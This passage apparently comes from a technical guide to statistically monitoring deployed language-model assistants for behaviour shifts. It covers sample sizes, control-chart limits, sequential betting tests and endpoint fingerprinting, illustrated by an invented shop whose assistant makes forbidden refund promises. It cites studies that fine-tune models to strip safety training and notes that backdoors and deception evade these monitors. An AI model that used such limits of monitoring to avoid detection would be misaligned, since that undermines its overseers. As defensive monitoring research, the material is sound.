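$B$ drops out because a scenario that was difficult for the assistant before is usually still difficult afterwards, and the subtraction removes that difficulty. Miller gives an equivalent formula in which $D$ equals the sum of the two between-scenario variances minus twice the covariance of the scores. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, the more strongly two models' scores on individual questions are correlated, the smaller the error of the difference.

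The shop multiplies the standard error, which is the square root of this variance, by 2.8 to get the minimum detectable change. With the usual 5% rate of false alarms, it reports a change only if the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true change were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured difference would fall short of that limit half the time. To exceed the limit 80% of the time, the true change has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes 2.80. Kaplan notes that a team should multiply the result by 1.16 for a 90% chance of detection, or by 1.29 for 95%.

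With 100 scenarios, four runs each time and $D = 0$, the standard error is 1.64 points and the minimum detectable change is 4.6 points. If the shop had used 100 new scenarios for the later measurement, the minimum detectable change would have been 8.8 points.

A minimum detectable change is for planning and shouldn't be used to judge a result. In this design, a measured difference of 3.5 points is below the minimum detectable change but still statistically significant, because it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 3.2 points. The shop would miss a true change of 3.5 points more often than it wants to.

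Some published figures, including Anand's minimum detectable differences, use only the 1.96, so a test would miss a real difference of that size half the time. The difference would have to be about 43% larger for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Many published improvements are too small even by the lower standard. Anand collected 60 from papers, and their median was 0.28 points, about half the smallest difference detectable with 30 questions.

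Wang shows how much pairing and repetition help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models are each right about half the time and the analyst compares their overall scores from one run, the scores must differ by 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Either pairing the problems or averaging over many runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps the paired comparison so much because, in the tests Wang studied, run-to-run noise was usually larger than the variation in the true difference between models from problem to problem. Those tests all measured correct answers, so a team can't assume the same for refusals or promises.

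### Extra runs for the baseline

The shop measures its baseline once but compares it with a new measurement every month, so extra baseline runs help every later comparison. With 100 scenarios and four runs at each monthly check, the minimum detectable change in percentage points is:

| Baseline runs per scenario | $D = 0$ | $D = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Unlimited | 3.3 | 4.3 |

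Going from 4 to 20 baseline runs requires a one-time collection of 1,600 more answers and improves every comparison by about a point. Going beyond 20 helps very little, because by then the four monthly runs produce most of the noise.

If the shop plans $m$ later checks, the variance of each comparison with the baseline is smallest, for a given total number of runs, when the baseline has $\sqrt{m}$ times as many runs as each check. For monthly checks over two years, $\sqrt{24}$ is about 4.9, so the baseline needs about five times as many runs as each check. A larger baseline is also safer because the shop can add runs to a later check but can't add any to the baseline once the provider has withdrawn the model. Any error left in the baseline shifts every later comparison in the same direction, which matters when the shop sets its alarm limits.

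### When the change differs between scenarios

The column for $D = 0$ assumes that an update changes the rate by the same amount in every scenario. The formula then depends only on the total number of runs, so 400 runs of a single scenario would detect a change as well as four runs of each of 100 scenarios. Running only one scenario is a bad plan, because an update may affect sale items but not late returns.

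A $D$ of 0.01 means that the true changes have a standard deviation of 10 points. For example, an update might raise the rate by about 33 points in a tenth of the scenarios and do nothing in the others, for an average rise of 3.3 points. Another might raise it by 10 points in half the scenarios and lower it by 10 points in the rest, which would leave the average unchanged.

With 400 answers at each measurement and $D = 0.01$, the shop could detect a change of 6.4 points with 40 scenarios, 5.4 with 100 and 4.8 with 400. Even if the shop ran its 100 scenarios an unlimited number of times before and after, it could not detect a change smaller than 2.8 points across disputes of this kind, because it would have looked at only 100 of them.

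That limit applies if the shop wants to say that the rate has risen by 3 points across disputes of this kind, because the margin of error then has to include $D/I$. The shop can leave $D/I$ out if it says only that the assistant now behaves differently on these 100 scenarios, since that claim doesn't cover any others. Wang considers this narrower claim appropriate only when the particular questions matter in themselves, as in a driving theory test whose questions are published. Monitoring seems to be another such case, because a real difference on fixed scenarios is enough to show that something has changed and to start an investigation, even if the size of the difference elsewhere is unknown.

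The shop can't know $D$ before an update, but it can estimate it roughly by comparing its assistant with an earlier version, or with the version from which it deliberately removed the refund policy. The estimate is the variance of the scenario-by-scenario differences minus $(W/R_0 + W/R_1)$, using each version's own $W$. In Kaplan's comparisons, $D$'s share of the noise was largest, at 25%, where the model had changed most. With one run on each side, a $D$ of 0.01 would make up about 8% of the shop's variance, so 0.01 is a reasonable value to plan with.

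### What one real design could detect

Kaplan reports the minimum detectable change for several comparisons in which he found little or no effect. In each comparison, the model answered all three sets of questions twice. The table gives the range in percentage points.

| Model | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5 to 3.2 | 5.2 to 5.7 | 11.1 to 14.7 |
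| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5 to 8.0 | 8.6 to 8.7 | 21.7 to 23.3 |
| Llama | 8.3 to 10.8 | 7.6 to 11.3 | 19.6 to 20.5 |

On the same self-interest questions, the smallest detectable change was 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on and 11 points for Llama, whose answers varied much more.

Kaplan estimates that detecting a 5-point change in the noisier cases would take 50 to 140 scenarios instead of 30. In the formula, the smallest detectable change shrinks with the square root of the number of scenarios. Reducing it from 10.8 points to 5, a factor of 2.16, therefore takes 2.16², or about 4.7, times as many. By the same arithmetic, detecting a 5-point change on the harmful requests would take roughly 170 to 760 questions. With the 35 questions he used, he could easily have missed a drop in refusals from 87% to 77%.

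He calculated these figures after the experiments, but they still help in interpreting a result of "no change". He also gives the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. For Qwen trained on 75% harmful advice and tested with reasoning on, any change in self-interest was probably within 2.9 points. For Llama trained on correct advice, the measured change was also small, at 2.2 points, but the range extended to 8.6 points. A report could describe both results as "no significant change", but the Llama result doesn't rule out a large change.

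### Answers that come in groups

A common mistake is to treat every answer as independent. The usual formula for the standard error of a rate, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, gives 1.5 points for all three of the shop's 400-answer designs. That figure is correct for 400 scenarios with one run each. For 40 scenarios with ten runs each, the correct figure is 3.2 points, more than twice as large.

The intraclass correlation, $\rho = B/(B+W)$, shows how much this matters. Treating grouped answers as independent understates the variance of a rate by a factor of

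$$1 + (R-1)\rho,$$

the *design effect*. The shop's $\rho$ is 0.4, so ten runs give a design effect of 4.6. Its 400 answers from 40 scenarios are worth about as much as 87 independent ones.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which don't require a separate estimate of $\rho$. The analyst subtracts the overall average from every score, adds up the results within each group, squares the group totals, sums them and divides by the square of the number of answers:

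$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i}(s_{ic}-\bar{s})\Big)^2.$$

Here $s_{ic}$ is the score of answer $i$ in group $c$. If the answers in a group tend to be high or low together, their deviations add up before squaring and the standard error grows. If the answers are unrelated, their deviations partly cancel.

Miller applied clustered standard errors to Anthropic models on published tests. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which puts the same mathematics problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. Translations are much like paraphrases, so a team that counts six wordings as six scenarios is likely to underestimate its standard error. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, implements clustered standard errors and power calculations.

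Treating repeated runs of the same problems as independent can make an interval too narrow or too wide, depending on the claim. Zhou and colleagues pooled all 495 runs of each model this way. The resulting interval was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems. For a claim about only the 99 problems tested, it was nearly twice as wide as necessary, because it counted lasting differences in difficulty between problems as random variation. With correct intervals for new problems, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the models' ranking.

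In a paired comparison, the answers for one scenario move together to the extent that the model's behaviour on that scenario has changed. Kaplan's design effects show this, ranging from 0.9, where he detected no change in Qwen, to 3.0, where the change was largest. It is safest to calculate one difference per scenario, averaged over its runs and wordings, and to treat those differences as the data. If the shop has four wordings of each scenario, it can use one for each of its four runs, as long as it uses the same four wordings each time it tests the model.

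None of these formulas accounts for error from the choice of scorer, and adding scenarios doesn't reduce that error. As a result, ordinary 95% intervals in Messing's simulations contained the true value less often as the number of questions grew.

### Rare behaviours

Very rare behaviours take far more answers to measure. As with random samples of real conversations, a behaviour with rate $p$ has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in $n$ independent runs when $np$ is about 3. If the shop repairs its assistant and then sees no forbidden promises in $n$ such runs, it can put an upper bound of about $3/n$ on the true rate, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below the shop's 1% limit takes about 300 clean runs.

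Three hundred runs spread across 30 scenarios would be weaker evidence than 300 runs that each used a different scenario. If all the runs on the 30 scenarios were clean, the shop could conclude that the average failure rate on those scenarios is below about 1%. But a random sample of 30 disputes has a 5% chance of missing a kind of dispute that makes up nearly 10% of the total, and the assistant might fail every time on disputes of that kind.

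Detecting a change between two low rates is harder still. For two separate sets of independent answers, the number needed from each version is

$$n = 7.85\times\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_1-p_0)^2},$$

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80, allowing for rounding. With $p_0$ = 0.4% and $p_1$ = 0.9%, this gives about 4,000 answers from each version, which is also Kaplan's figure. On average, the team would then be comparing 16 bad answers with 36. A team that collects 1,000 answers a month would need four months' worth on each side.

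The figure of 4,000 holds only if the answers are independent. A design effect of 3, the highest Kaplan found, would raise it to about 12,000. He points out that Betley and colleagues' well-known misalignment evaluation has only eight questions, so more replies can't make up for the lack of different situations. He grants that such low rates can be informative when researchers pool them across many models.

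Pairing doesn't help much if the behaviour is equally rare in every scenario, because there are hardly any differences in difficulty to remove. It helps more if the behaviour is concentrated in a few scenarios.

Using scenarios that provoke the behaviour more frequently is often a better option. Detecting a doubling in its rate from 0.4% to 0.8% takes about 5,800 independent answers from each version, while detecting a doubling from 10% to 20% takes about 200. However, an update might change the assistant's behaviour in ordinary conversations but not in these scenarios, or the reverse.

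### Intervals for small samples

The margins so far assume that an average of many results follows the bell-shaped normal curve. This assumption is less accurate for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. With no bad answers in 50 independent runs, the usual formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. With two bad answers in 50, it gives -1.4% to 9.4%, which includes impossible negative rates.

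Researchers disagree on how many questions are needed to use the normal approximation. Wang considers it adequate above about 100, while Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against it with fewer than a few hundred. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the approximation.

For a single rate, the Wilson interval is an easy replacement:

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

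where $\hat{p}$ is the measured rate and $z$ is 1.96. For two bad answers in 50, it runs from 1.1% to 13.5%, and for none in 50, from 0% to 7.1%. It still assumes independent answers, so for grouped answers the shop can make a rough correction by using the effective number in place of $n$. With 40 scenarios, ten runs each and a measured rate of 10%, the effective number is 87 and the interval runs from about 5% to 18%.

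Resampling whole scenarios, as Kaplan does, accounts for the grouping but can't make up for too few events. If none of the recorded answers is bad, none of the resampled ones will be either, and the interval will again have zero width.

### Working out the size

The shop starts with a pilot of perhaps 50 scenarios with four runs each. The pilot needs at least two runs per scenario, because a single run can't separate $B$ from $W$. Zhou and colleagues found that a pilot of two or three runs on half their problems predicted the limit on repetition for the other half with an average error of 0.18 to 0.27, and that the error was still 0.16 with all five runs. Mustahsan and colleagues advise more runs for agents, because their estimates of the intraclass correlation settled only after 8 to 16 runs, or 32 and more for complex tasks. A rough estimate is usually enough for planning, since a 20% error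 in $W$ changes the required number of scenarios by at most 20%.

A pilot can also help the team decide how to use its calls. Messing compared ways of estimating a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test with a fixed number of calls. One was to ask each question three times. Another was to use a 30-question pilot to decide where more calls would help most, which meant asking new questions first and trying new wordings once those ran out. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the pilot.

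The shop then has to decide what size of change matters, which is a business decision. It might decide that a rise from 10% to 15% would cost enough in unwanted refunds to justify an investigation. With that change written as $\delta$, it solves the formula for the number of scenarios:

$$I = \frac{7.85\,(D + W/R_0 + W/R_1)}{\delta^2}.$$

With $D = 0.01$, 20 baseline runs, four later runs and $\delta = 0.05$, the shop would need 83 scenarios. To detect a change of 3 points, it would need 229.

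Miller uses the same formula in an example that is often a starting point for planning. In the example, detecting a difference of 3 points requires 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new tests should contain at least 1,000. The calculation mistakenly uses a paired variance of 1/9. Two sets of scores with a variance of 1/12 each and a correlation of 0.5 have a paired variance of 1/12, so the correct answer is about 727 questions. The number depends on the assumed variances, so a team should use its own variances.

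The shop should use more than 83 scenarios, because the formula assumes that $W$ stays the same, but the answers will vary more if the rate rises to 15%. If $W$ grows in proportion to $p(1-p)$, 100 scenarios are just enough to detect a rise of 5 points.

The shop therefore settles on 100 scenarios, with 20 runs of each for the baseline and four at each monthly check. That is 2,000 answers at the start and 400 a month. The baseline will estimate the rate on these 100 scenarios to within about 1 point, and the rate across all such disputes to within about 4 points. If the shop can't afford this, it can use fewer scenarios, but it will then detect only larger changes. It should work out the smallest change it could detect and record that with the baseline.

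## Setting the limits of normal variation

The invented shop has 2,000 baseline answers across its 100 scenarios, with a rate of 10%, and plans to collect 400 new answers at each check. If nothing has changed, the difference between a check and the baseline has a standard error of 1.27 percentage points, by the formula for paired comparisons. The shop still needs a rule for which differences to investigate.

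### Was the baseline period stable?

Suppose the shop collected its 20 runs of each scenario over ten days, two a day, and compares the daily rates as before. If run-to-run noise is the only source of variation, nearly all of the rates should fall within three standard deviations of 10%, between about 5% and 15%.

A slow trend can stay within that range, so the shop should also compare the rate in the first ten runs of each scenario with the rate in the last ten. For a stable assistant, the difference has a standard error of about 1 point, so a difference of more than 2 points suggests the rate was already changing while the shop was recording its baseline.

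If the days differ more than they should and the shop can't remove the cause, it has to widen its limits to allow for the extra variation. Suppose daily conditions add a standard deviation of 1 point. A check made on a single day includes all of that day's deviation, so the standard error rises from 1.27 to 1.65 points. Limits based on 1.27 would then produce false alarms in about 13% of checks instead of 5%. The rest of this example assumes that the shop found no extra variation.

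### From a change that matters to a limit

The usual 95% limits lie 1.96 standard errors either side of the baseline, at about 7.5% and 12.5%. An unchanged assistant will fall outside them in one check out of 20, on average. That may be tolerable for a single comparison, but if the shop checks weekly instead of monthly, it can expect 2.6 false alarms a year. After a few of those, its staff may stop taking alarms seriously.

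Control charts traditionally use three standard errors, which puts the shop's limits at about 6.2% and 13.8%. The expected number of false alarms in 52 checks falls to about 0.14, or one in seven years. The shop pays for this by missing more real changes:

| Limits | Range without an alarm | False alarms expected in 52 checks | Chance that one check detects a rise to 13% | Chance that one check detects a rise to 15% |
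|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 standard errors | 7.5% to 12.5% | 2.6 | 64% | 95% |
| 3 standard errors | 6.2% to 13.8% | 0.14 | 28% | 79% |

The shop decided earlier that a rise to 15% would justify an investigation. The wider limits suit this shop well because they detect a rise of that size about four times out of five at the first check, and a lasting rise can still be detected a week later. If a rise to 13% mattered, the shop would do better to collect more answers than to use the narrower limits and accept 2.6 false alarms a year.

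Before relying on the limits, the shop should test them on a change of known size. Kaplan's graded doses of harmful training data are a better model for this than simply deleting the refund policy from the system prompt, which would produce too large a change to be a demanding test. The shop can create a smaller change by mixing answers from the assistant with and without the policy. If the assistant without the policy promises forbidden refunds in 60% of runs, a set with one in ten answers from that version has an expected rate of 15%. The shop can draw many such sets and count how many cross the limits. About 80% should, while hardly any sets of purely normal answers should. The normal answers have to come from extra runs, because those used to set the baseline will fit it too closely.

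### The baseline's error affects every check

The standard error of 1.27 points combines the sampling error in one week's 400 answers (1.16 points) with the sampling error in the 2,000 baseline answers (0.52 points). The weekly error changes because the shop samples new answers each week, but the baseline error stays the same all year.

*A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* expresses this with a standard identity. If $Y$ is the difference the shop observes and $\hat\theta$ is its estimated baseline, then

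$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid\hat\theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y\mid\hat\theta]\big).$$

The first term is the week-to-week variation around a given baseline, and the second is the variation among the baselines that the shop might have recorded. An analyst who treats the estimated baseline as exact leaves out the second term, which for the shop is one sixth of the total.

The effect of that sixth depends on which baseline the shop happened to draw. If the measured 10% were exactly right, the 95% limits would produce about 1.7 false alarms a year. If the true rate on these scenarios were 11%, they would produce about 5. A baseline of this size will be off by more than one percentage point about one time in 20. The figure of 2.6 is an average over all the baselines the shop might have drawn, and the shop can't tell how accurate its own is. Repeating a suspicious check is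 a good way to rule out one week's bad luck, but the second check uses the same baseline, so any error in the baseline affects it too.

Smaller baselines make this much worse. With four baseline runs per scenario, an equally unlucky shop would have a baseline about 2.2 points too low and would get about 10 false alarms a year, even though its limits would be wider. The manufacturing rule of thumb of 20 to 25 small samples, or about 100 observations, doesn't protect against this, because a yes-or-no answer carries much less information than a measurement such as the thickness of a wafer. A single run of each of the shop's scenarios would satisfy the rule, but the baseline would then have a standard error of 2.3 points, twice that of a weekly check.

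*Statistical process control via p-values* (Nguyen and Wang, 2026) gives lower bounds on the average wait for a first false alarm. If an unchanged system has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of triggering an alarm at each check, whatever happened at earlier checks, the average wait is at least $1/\alpha$ checks. If the same limit applies to each check but nothing is assumed about how the checks depend on one another, the average wait is at least $(1+1/\alpha)/2$ checks. For weekly checks with $\alpha$ set at 5%, the bounds are 20 weeks and 10.5 weeks.

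Nguyen and Wang apply the longer figure to monitoring against a Phase I sample, but the figure's condition doesn't hold with an unlucky baseline, which raises the risk at every check. Twenty weeks is still correct for the shop as an average over possible baselines, but if the shop's baseline were one point too low, its average wait would be about 10 weeks.

Many charts have additional rules to catch smaller changes. One of the Western Electric rules, published in 1958, raises an alarm after eight results in a row on the same side of the baseline. With a perfect baseline, any given eight weeks would trigger this alarm by chance 0.8% of the time. If the baseline is one point too low, they will trigger it about 18% of the time.

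Another way to detect small, lasting changes is to average over time. An *exponentially weighted moving average* combines each new rate $x_t$ with the previous average,

$$z_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda)z_{t-1},$$

so that older results gradually lose influence. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the weekly noise eventually shrinks from 1.16 points to 0.39, but the baseline's 0.52 remains and becomes the larger part. However many weeks the shop averages, it can't reliably detect a change below about 1.5 points with this baseline.

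An alarm also doesn't identify its cause, which may be a change in the assistant or in the scorer. To check the scorer, the shop can have it relabel some stored baseline answers. If the rate on those answers has changed, the scorer is at least part of the problem.

### Many behaviours at once

Suppose a team monitors 20 independent behaviours, about as many as OpenAI tracks in ChatGPT. If it checks each at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is

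$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%.$$

The chance of a false alarm would be somewhat lower if some behaviours tended to rise and fall together, but the team would still get one in many of its checks.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of any false alarm by the number of behaviours. With 20 behaviours, each gets 0.25%, which corresponds to limits of 3.02 standard errors. The shop's three-standard-error limits are nearly right if the behaviours are checked once. The Holm method gives the same guarantee and is never less sensitive. It uses each behaviour's p-value, which is the chance of a result at least as extreme if nothing has changed. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and flags behaviours until it reaches a p-value above its threshold. Both methods work whether or not the behaviours are related.

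Neither of these corrections accounts for repeated checks over time. Checking 20 behaviours weekly makes 1,040 comparisons a year, and three-standard-error limits would produce about 2.8 false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm over the year at 5%, the limits would have to be set at 4.06 standard errors. If all 20 behaviours varied as much as the false refund promises do, the smallest change that a single check detects 80% of the time would grow from 4.9 points to 6.2. A team can avoid some of this loss of sensitivity by naming the two or three behaviours it fears most before monitoring starts and giving them a larger share of the 5%.

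Process engineers sometimes replace many charts with one. Hotelling's $T^2$ statistic measures how far all the results together lie from their baseline averages, taking into account how they normally vary together:

$$T^2 = (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

Here $x$ is the list of new rates, $\mu$ the list of baseline rates, and $\Sigma$ the matrix of their variances and covariances. A pair of behaviours that normally rise together but have moved in opposite directions will stand out, even if each is within its own limits. But the team has to estimate $\Sigma$ from the baseline, and for 20 behaviours $\Sigma$ has 210 different entries. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* points out that this takes a large Phase I sample. The team also has to work out afterwards which behaviour set off the alarm.

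### A test that allows constant checking

The more often a team checks against fixed limits, the more false alarms it gets. Sequential tests avoid this by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often the team checks. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents one designed for language models.

The test uses a scoring function that gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, for example for how toxic it is. A model's answers to prompts drawn at random from some collection produce a distribution of scores, called its behaviour distribution. The test checks whether the distance between the old and new models' distributions exceeds a tolerance $\epsilon$, which the team chooses. With $\epsilon = 0$, any difference counts.

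The test works like a gambler who bets that the model has changed. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Both models answer each new prompt, with scores $s$ for the old model and $s'$ for the new one, and the wealth is multiplied by the *betting score*

$$S = \frac{1+\phi(s)-\phi(s')}{e^{\epsilon}}.$$

The function $\phi$ is a small neural network that learns from earlier answers which scores have become more or less common. It bets only on answers it has not yet been trained on. Its output stays between -1/2 and 1/2, so the wealth can't become negative.

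Richter and colleagues define the distance between the two distributions as the largest average value of $\phi(s)-\phi(s')$ for any permitted $\phi$. If the true distance is within the tolerance, the numerator averages at most $1+\epsilon$, which is at most $e^{\epsilon}$. The average betting score is then at most 1, so the gambler is playing a fair or losing game. The chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is therefore at most $\alpha$, by Ville's inequality. With $\alpha$ = 5%, the alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 20.

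Suppose the invented shop used this test with $\epsilon = 0$ and a fixed bet in which $\phi$ is 0.2 lower for a forbidden promise than for any other answer. If only the new assistant makes the promise, the test multiplies its wealth by 1.2. If only the old one does, it multiplies its wealth by 0.8, and otherwise the wealth stays the same. If the assistant hasn't changed, gains and losses are equally likely. If the rate of forbidden promises has risen from 10% to 15% and the answers are independent, gains are more common, and the wealth grows by about 0.56% per prompt. It reaches 20 after roughly 530 prompts, early in the second week of checks.

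Richter and colleagues tested the method on toxicity. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each. The models answered prompts from the public RealToxicityPrompts collection, and Perspective API, an automatic service, scored the answers. For Llama 3, even the versions closest to the original model triggered the alarm within 2,000 prompts in almost 80% of tests, and more heavily altered versions needed fewer prompts.

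In tests comparing each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. Each model was tested this way only 24 times, which is too few to confirm a rate that low, so the guarantee depends mainly on the mathematics.

Fine-tuning Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as translation and writing code, also made its answers more toxic. At low tolerances, the test detected the change in all five resulting models every time. One group, which included turning code into text and detecting stereotypes, changed the model's behaviour more than deliberately training it to refuse less did.

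Richter and colleagues chose a tolerance by measuring the distance produced by a change they considered harmless. For the toxicity test, they changed the sampling settings, and for a translation test, they added worked examples to plain prompts. A team can do the same with any monitoring method, since most people find it easier to name a harmless change than a number.

With a tolerance above zero, though, the test can lose a lot of power on a yes-or-no behaviour. Dividing by $e^{\epsilon}$ lowers the logarithm of the wealth by $\epsilon$ at every prompt, and in the shop's example even the best possible bet raises it by only about 0.006. For this kind of behaviour, the distance is at most the change in the rate, so a tolerance of one point corresponds to an $\epsilon$ of about 0.01. The wealth would then shrink on average despite a true rise of five points. The proof that the test eventually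 detects every change beyond the tolerance relies on the wealth continuing to grow, so it doesn't apply here. The shop would do better to use $\epsilon = 0$ and decide separately whether a detected change is large enough to matter.

Each new prompt also needs a fresh answer from the old model. The shop's 2,000 stored answers would last five weeks at 400 a week. Reusing them after that would break the guarantee, because the bets would come from a network that had already been trained on those answers. A late change can also take longer to detect, because the wealth may have shrunk by then.

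Richter and colleagues add that the test isn't designed to detect backdoors, which are bad behaviours that appear only after a rare trigger, and that some behaviours, such as deception, are hard to score. The exact test extends easily to several behaviours, but they leave open how to set a tolerance for more than one.

### Tests for any change in the output

The methods so far require a scorer and a chosen behaviour. A team can also test whether the model's output has changed in any way, which takes far fewer resources.

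Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe Stability Monitor, a service that takes a "fingerprint" of a hosted model every few hours. Each fingerprint uses 800 requests from a fixed set of prompts, with answers of only a few tokens. Software turns every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each prompt, the system then calculates the energy distance between the old answers $X$ and the new answers $Y$:

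$$2E\lVert X-Y\rVert - E\lVert X-X'\rVert - E\lVert Y-Y'\rVert.$$

The test statistic compares the typical distance between an old and a new answer with the typical distances within each group. It is zero if both groups come from the same distribution. To get a p-value, the system adds up the distances for all prompts, then shuffles the old and new answers many times and counts how often the shuffled total is at least as large as the real one. The system accumulates evidence from successive fingerprints and raises an alarm when that evidence passes a threshold.

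Leshin and colleagues tested five kinds of change on models they hosted themselves. The first fingerprint after the change was enough to detect a different model family, a new version, different serving software and weights stored with less precision. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests. They report no false alarms around these changes, but give no false-alarm rate for longer periods. Every comparison uses the same baseline fingerprint, so if that fingerprint were unusual by chance, it would affect them all.

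In live monitoring of Kimi K2 in November 2025, nearly every fingerprint from one provider set off an alarm, while the developer's own service showed no changes. In December, another provider confirmed that an alarm had coincided with a hardware switch after a machine failed. A customer who saw these alarms would know that the output had changed, but not whether the model had become more or less safe.

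*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that needs far fewer requests. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable first token of the answer, so repeated requests at temperature 0 sometimes return one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that only one appears. To find such prompts, the researchers send many very short random inputs three times each and keep those that get different answers.

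Every check sends five of these prompts three times each. When two tokens are tied, all three answers to a prompt will match a quarter of the time by chance, so B3IT averages over the prompts. In tests on nine small models that were deliberately altered, it scored 0.9 at separating changed from unchanged models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hourly checks at this setting would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The closest competitor that also needed only the model's answers cost $67 a year and scored 0.88. B3IT still scored 0.87 on models that had received a single step of fine-tuning.

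A score of 0.9 isn't a false-alarm rate, and even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms a year if the check ran hourly. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and counted only changes that followed at least four stable days and lasted at least four more. They found eight. A provider's public log confirmed one of them and showed that the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

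The researchers found suitable prompts for the method on 78% of 131 services. It failed on two that hide the model's reasoning, because it requires access to the first token.

| Method | One check | What an alarm means | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's baseline (invented) | 400 full answers, each scored | The rate of forbidden promises has probably moved | Other behaviours, and the cause |
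| Stability Monitor | 800 answers of a few tokens | Short answers to general prompts have changed | Whether any behaviour that matters has changed |
| B3IT | 15 answers, first token only | The model or its serving has changed, perhaps very slightly | Whether any behaviour that matters has changed |

The shop could run one of the cheap tests every hour and, if the alarm persists, run its weekly check of 400 answers early. It should still keep the regular weekly checks, because a general test that bypasses the shop's own system prompt and order-lookup tool won't detect a fault in either.

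### Fingerprints of agent runs

For an agent, a team can compare how it works instead of the text it produces. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reduces each run to 14 numbers, including which tools the agent used, how many steps it took, whether it recovered from errors and how much the run cost. It then uses a Hotelling test to compare these numbers between the old and new versions. This could reveal a change that a pass rate alone would miss, such as an agent starting to use a slower set of tools while still getting every answer right.

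The reported results are weaker than they look because the paper's figures are inconsistent. In the abstract and main table, Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected changes 86% of the time, compared with 0% for pass-or-fail testing, but a figure caption and the text give 79% for what appears to be the same result. For the complete system, the table gives 94% and the text gives 98%.

Every agent passed every time, so there was no drop for pass-or-fail testing to find, and the 0% doesn't show that the testing missed a fault. The description of the experiment also doesn't mention a deliberate change between the compared groups. Without one, nobody can tell a correct detection from a false alarm. Bhardwaj states that experiments with deliberately introduced faults are still in preparation.

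The complete system also appears to cost nothing, because it analyses stored runs instead of making new ones. This can help a team check old records, but the team has to run a new version to learn how it behaves. The shop already records the share of runs in which its assistant looks up the order, so it can still set alarm limits for that behaviour.

### No alarm does not mean no change

Bhardwaj's system can also return "inconclusive" when there is too little evidence either way. A monitoring rule with only two results, "alarm" and "no alarm", lacks this option, and people easily read "no alarm" as "no change". A team that collects less data has wider limits, so it will see "no alarm" more often.

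The shop needs an *equivalence test* to claim that nothing important has changed. The shop chooses the smallest change that would matter, here 5 points in either direction, and calculates a 90% interval for the difference from the baseline. If the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero, the shop can rule out a change that large. If the true change were 5 points, the shop would wrongly rule it out at most 5% of the time.

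The interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the measured difference, or about 2.1 points. With the three-standard-error limits, each weekly rate then falls into one of three groups:

| Rate at the weekly check | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 7.1% to 12.9% | No change as large as 5 points |
| 6.2% to 7.1%, or 12.9% to 13.8% | Inconclusive: collect more answers |
| Below 6.2% or above 13.8% | Alarm |

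A rate of 13.5% doesn't set off the alarm, but the true rate could still have risen by more than 5 points. An unchanged assistant will get the first verdict about 98% of the time, so the shop will rarely have to collect more answers unnecessarily.

A small test may never be able to show that behaviour is stable. If the shop had run 50 scenarios twice each, the interval would have extended 5.4 points either side, so even a rate identical to the baseline could not have ruled out a change of 5 points. The shop would have had very few alarms, but their absence would have been almost no evidence that its assistant was stable.

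A team has to set the margin before it sees the results, as in the method for testing faster inference that Kaplan adapted for his study. Otherwise it can always choose a margin just wide enough to contain the interval it got. The shop should store its 5-point margin with the baseline, next to the alarm limits and the standard error they are based on.

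## When the system changes: what the old baseline still says

The invented shop's limits apply to one configuration. Sooner or later the shop will edit its system prompt or move to a newer model, and its 2,000 baseline answers will describe an assistant that customers no longer use. The answers remain a correct record of the old assistant, and the shop can compare the new one with it if the scenarios and scoring are the same. To identify the cause of a difference, the shop also has to make sure that only one part of the configuration differs between the two sets of runs.

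### What each kind of change leaves intact

| What changed | What the shop can still do | What it can no longer rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Compare the rates scenario by scenario | The old alarm limits and the scorer's old error rates |
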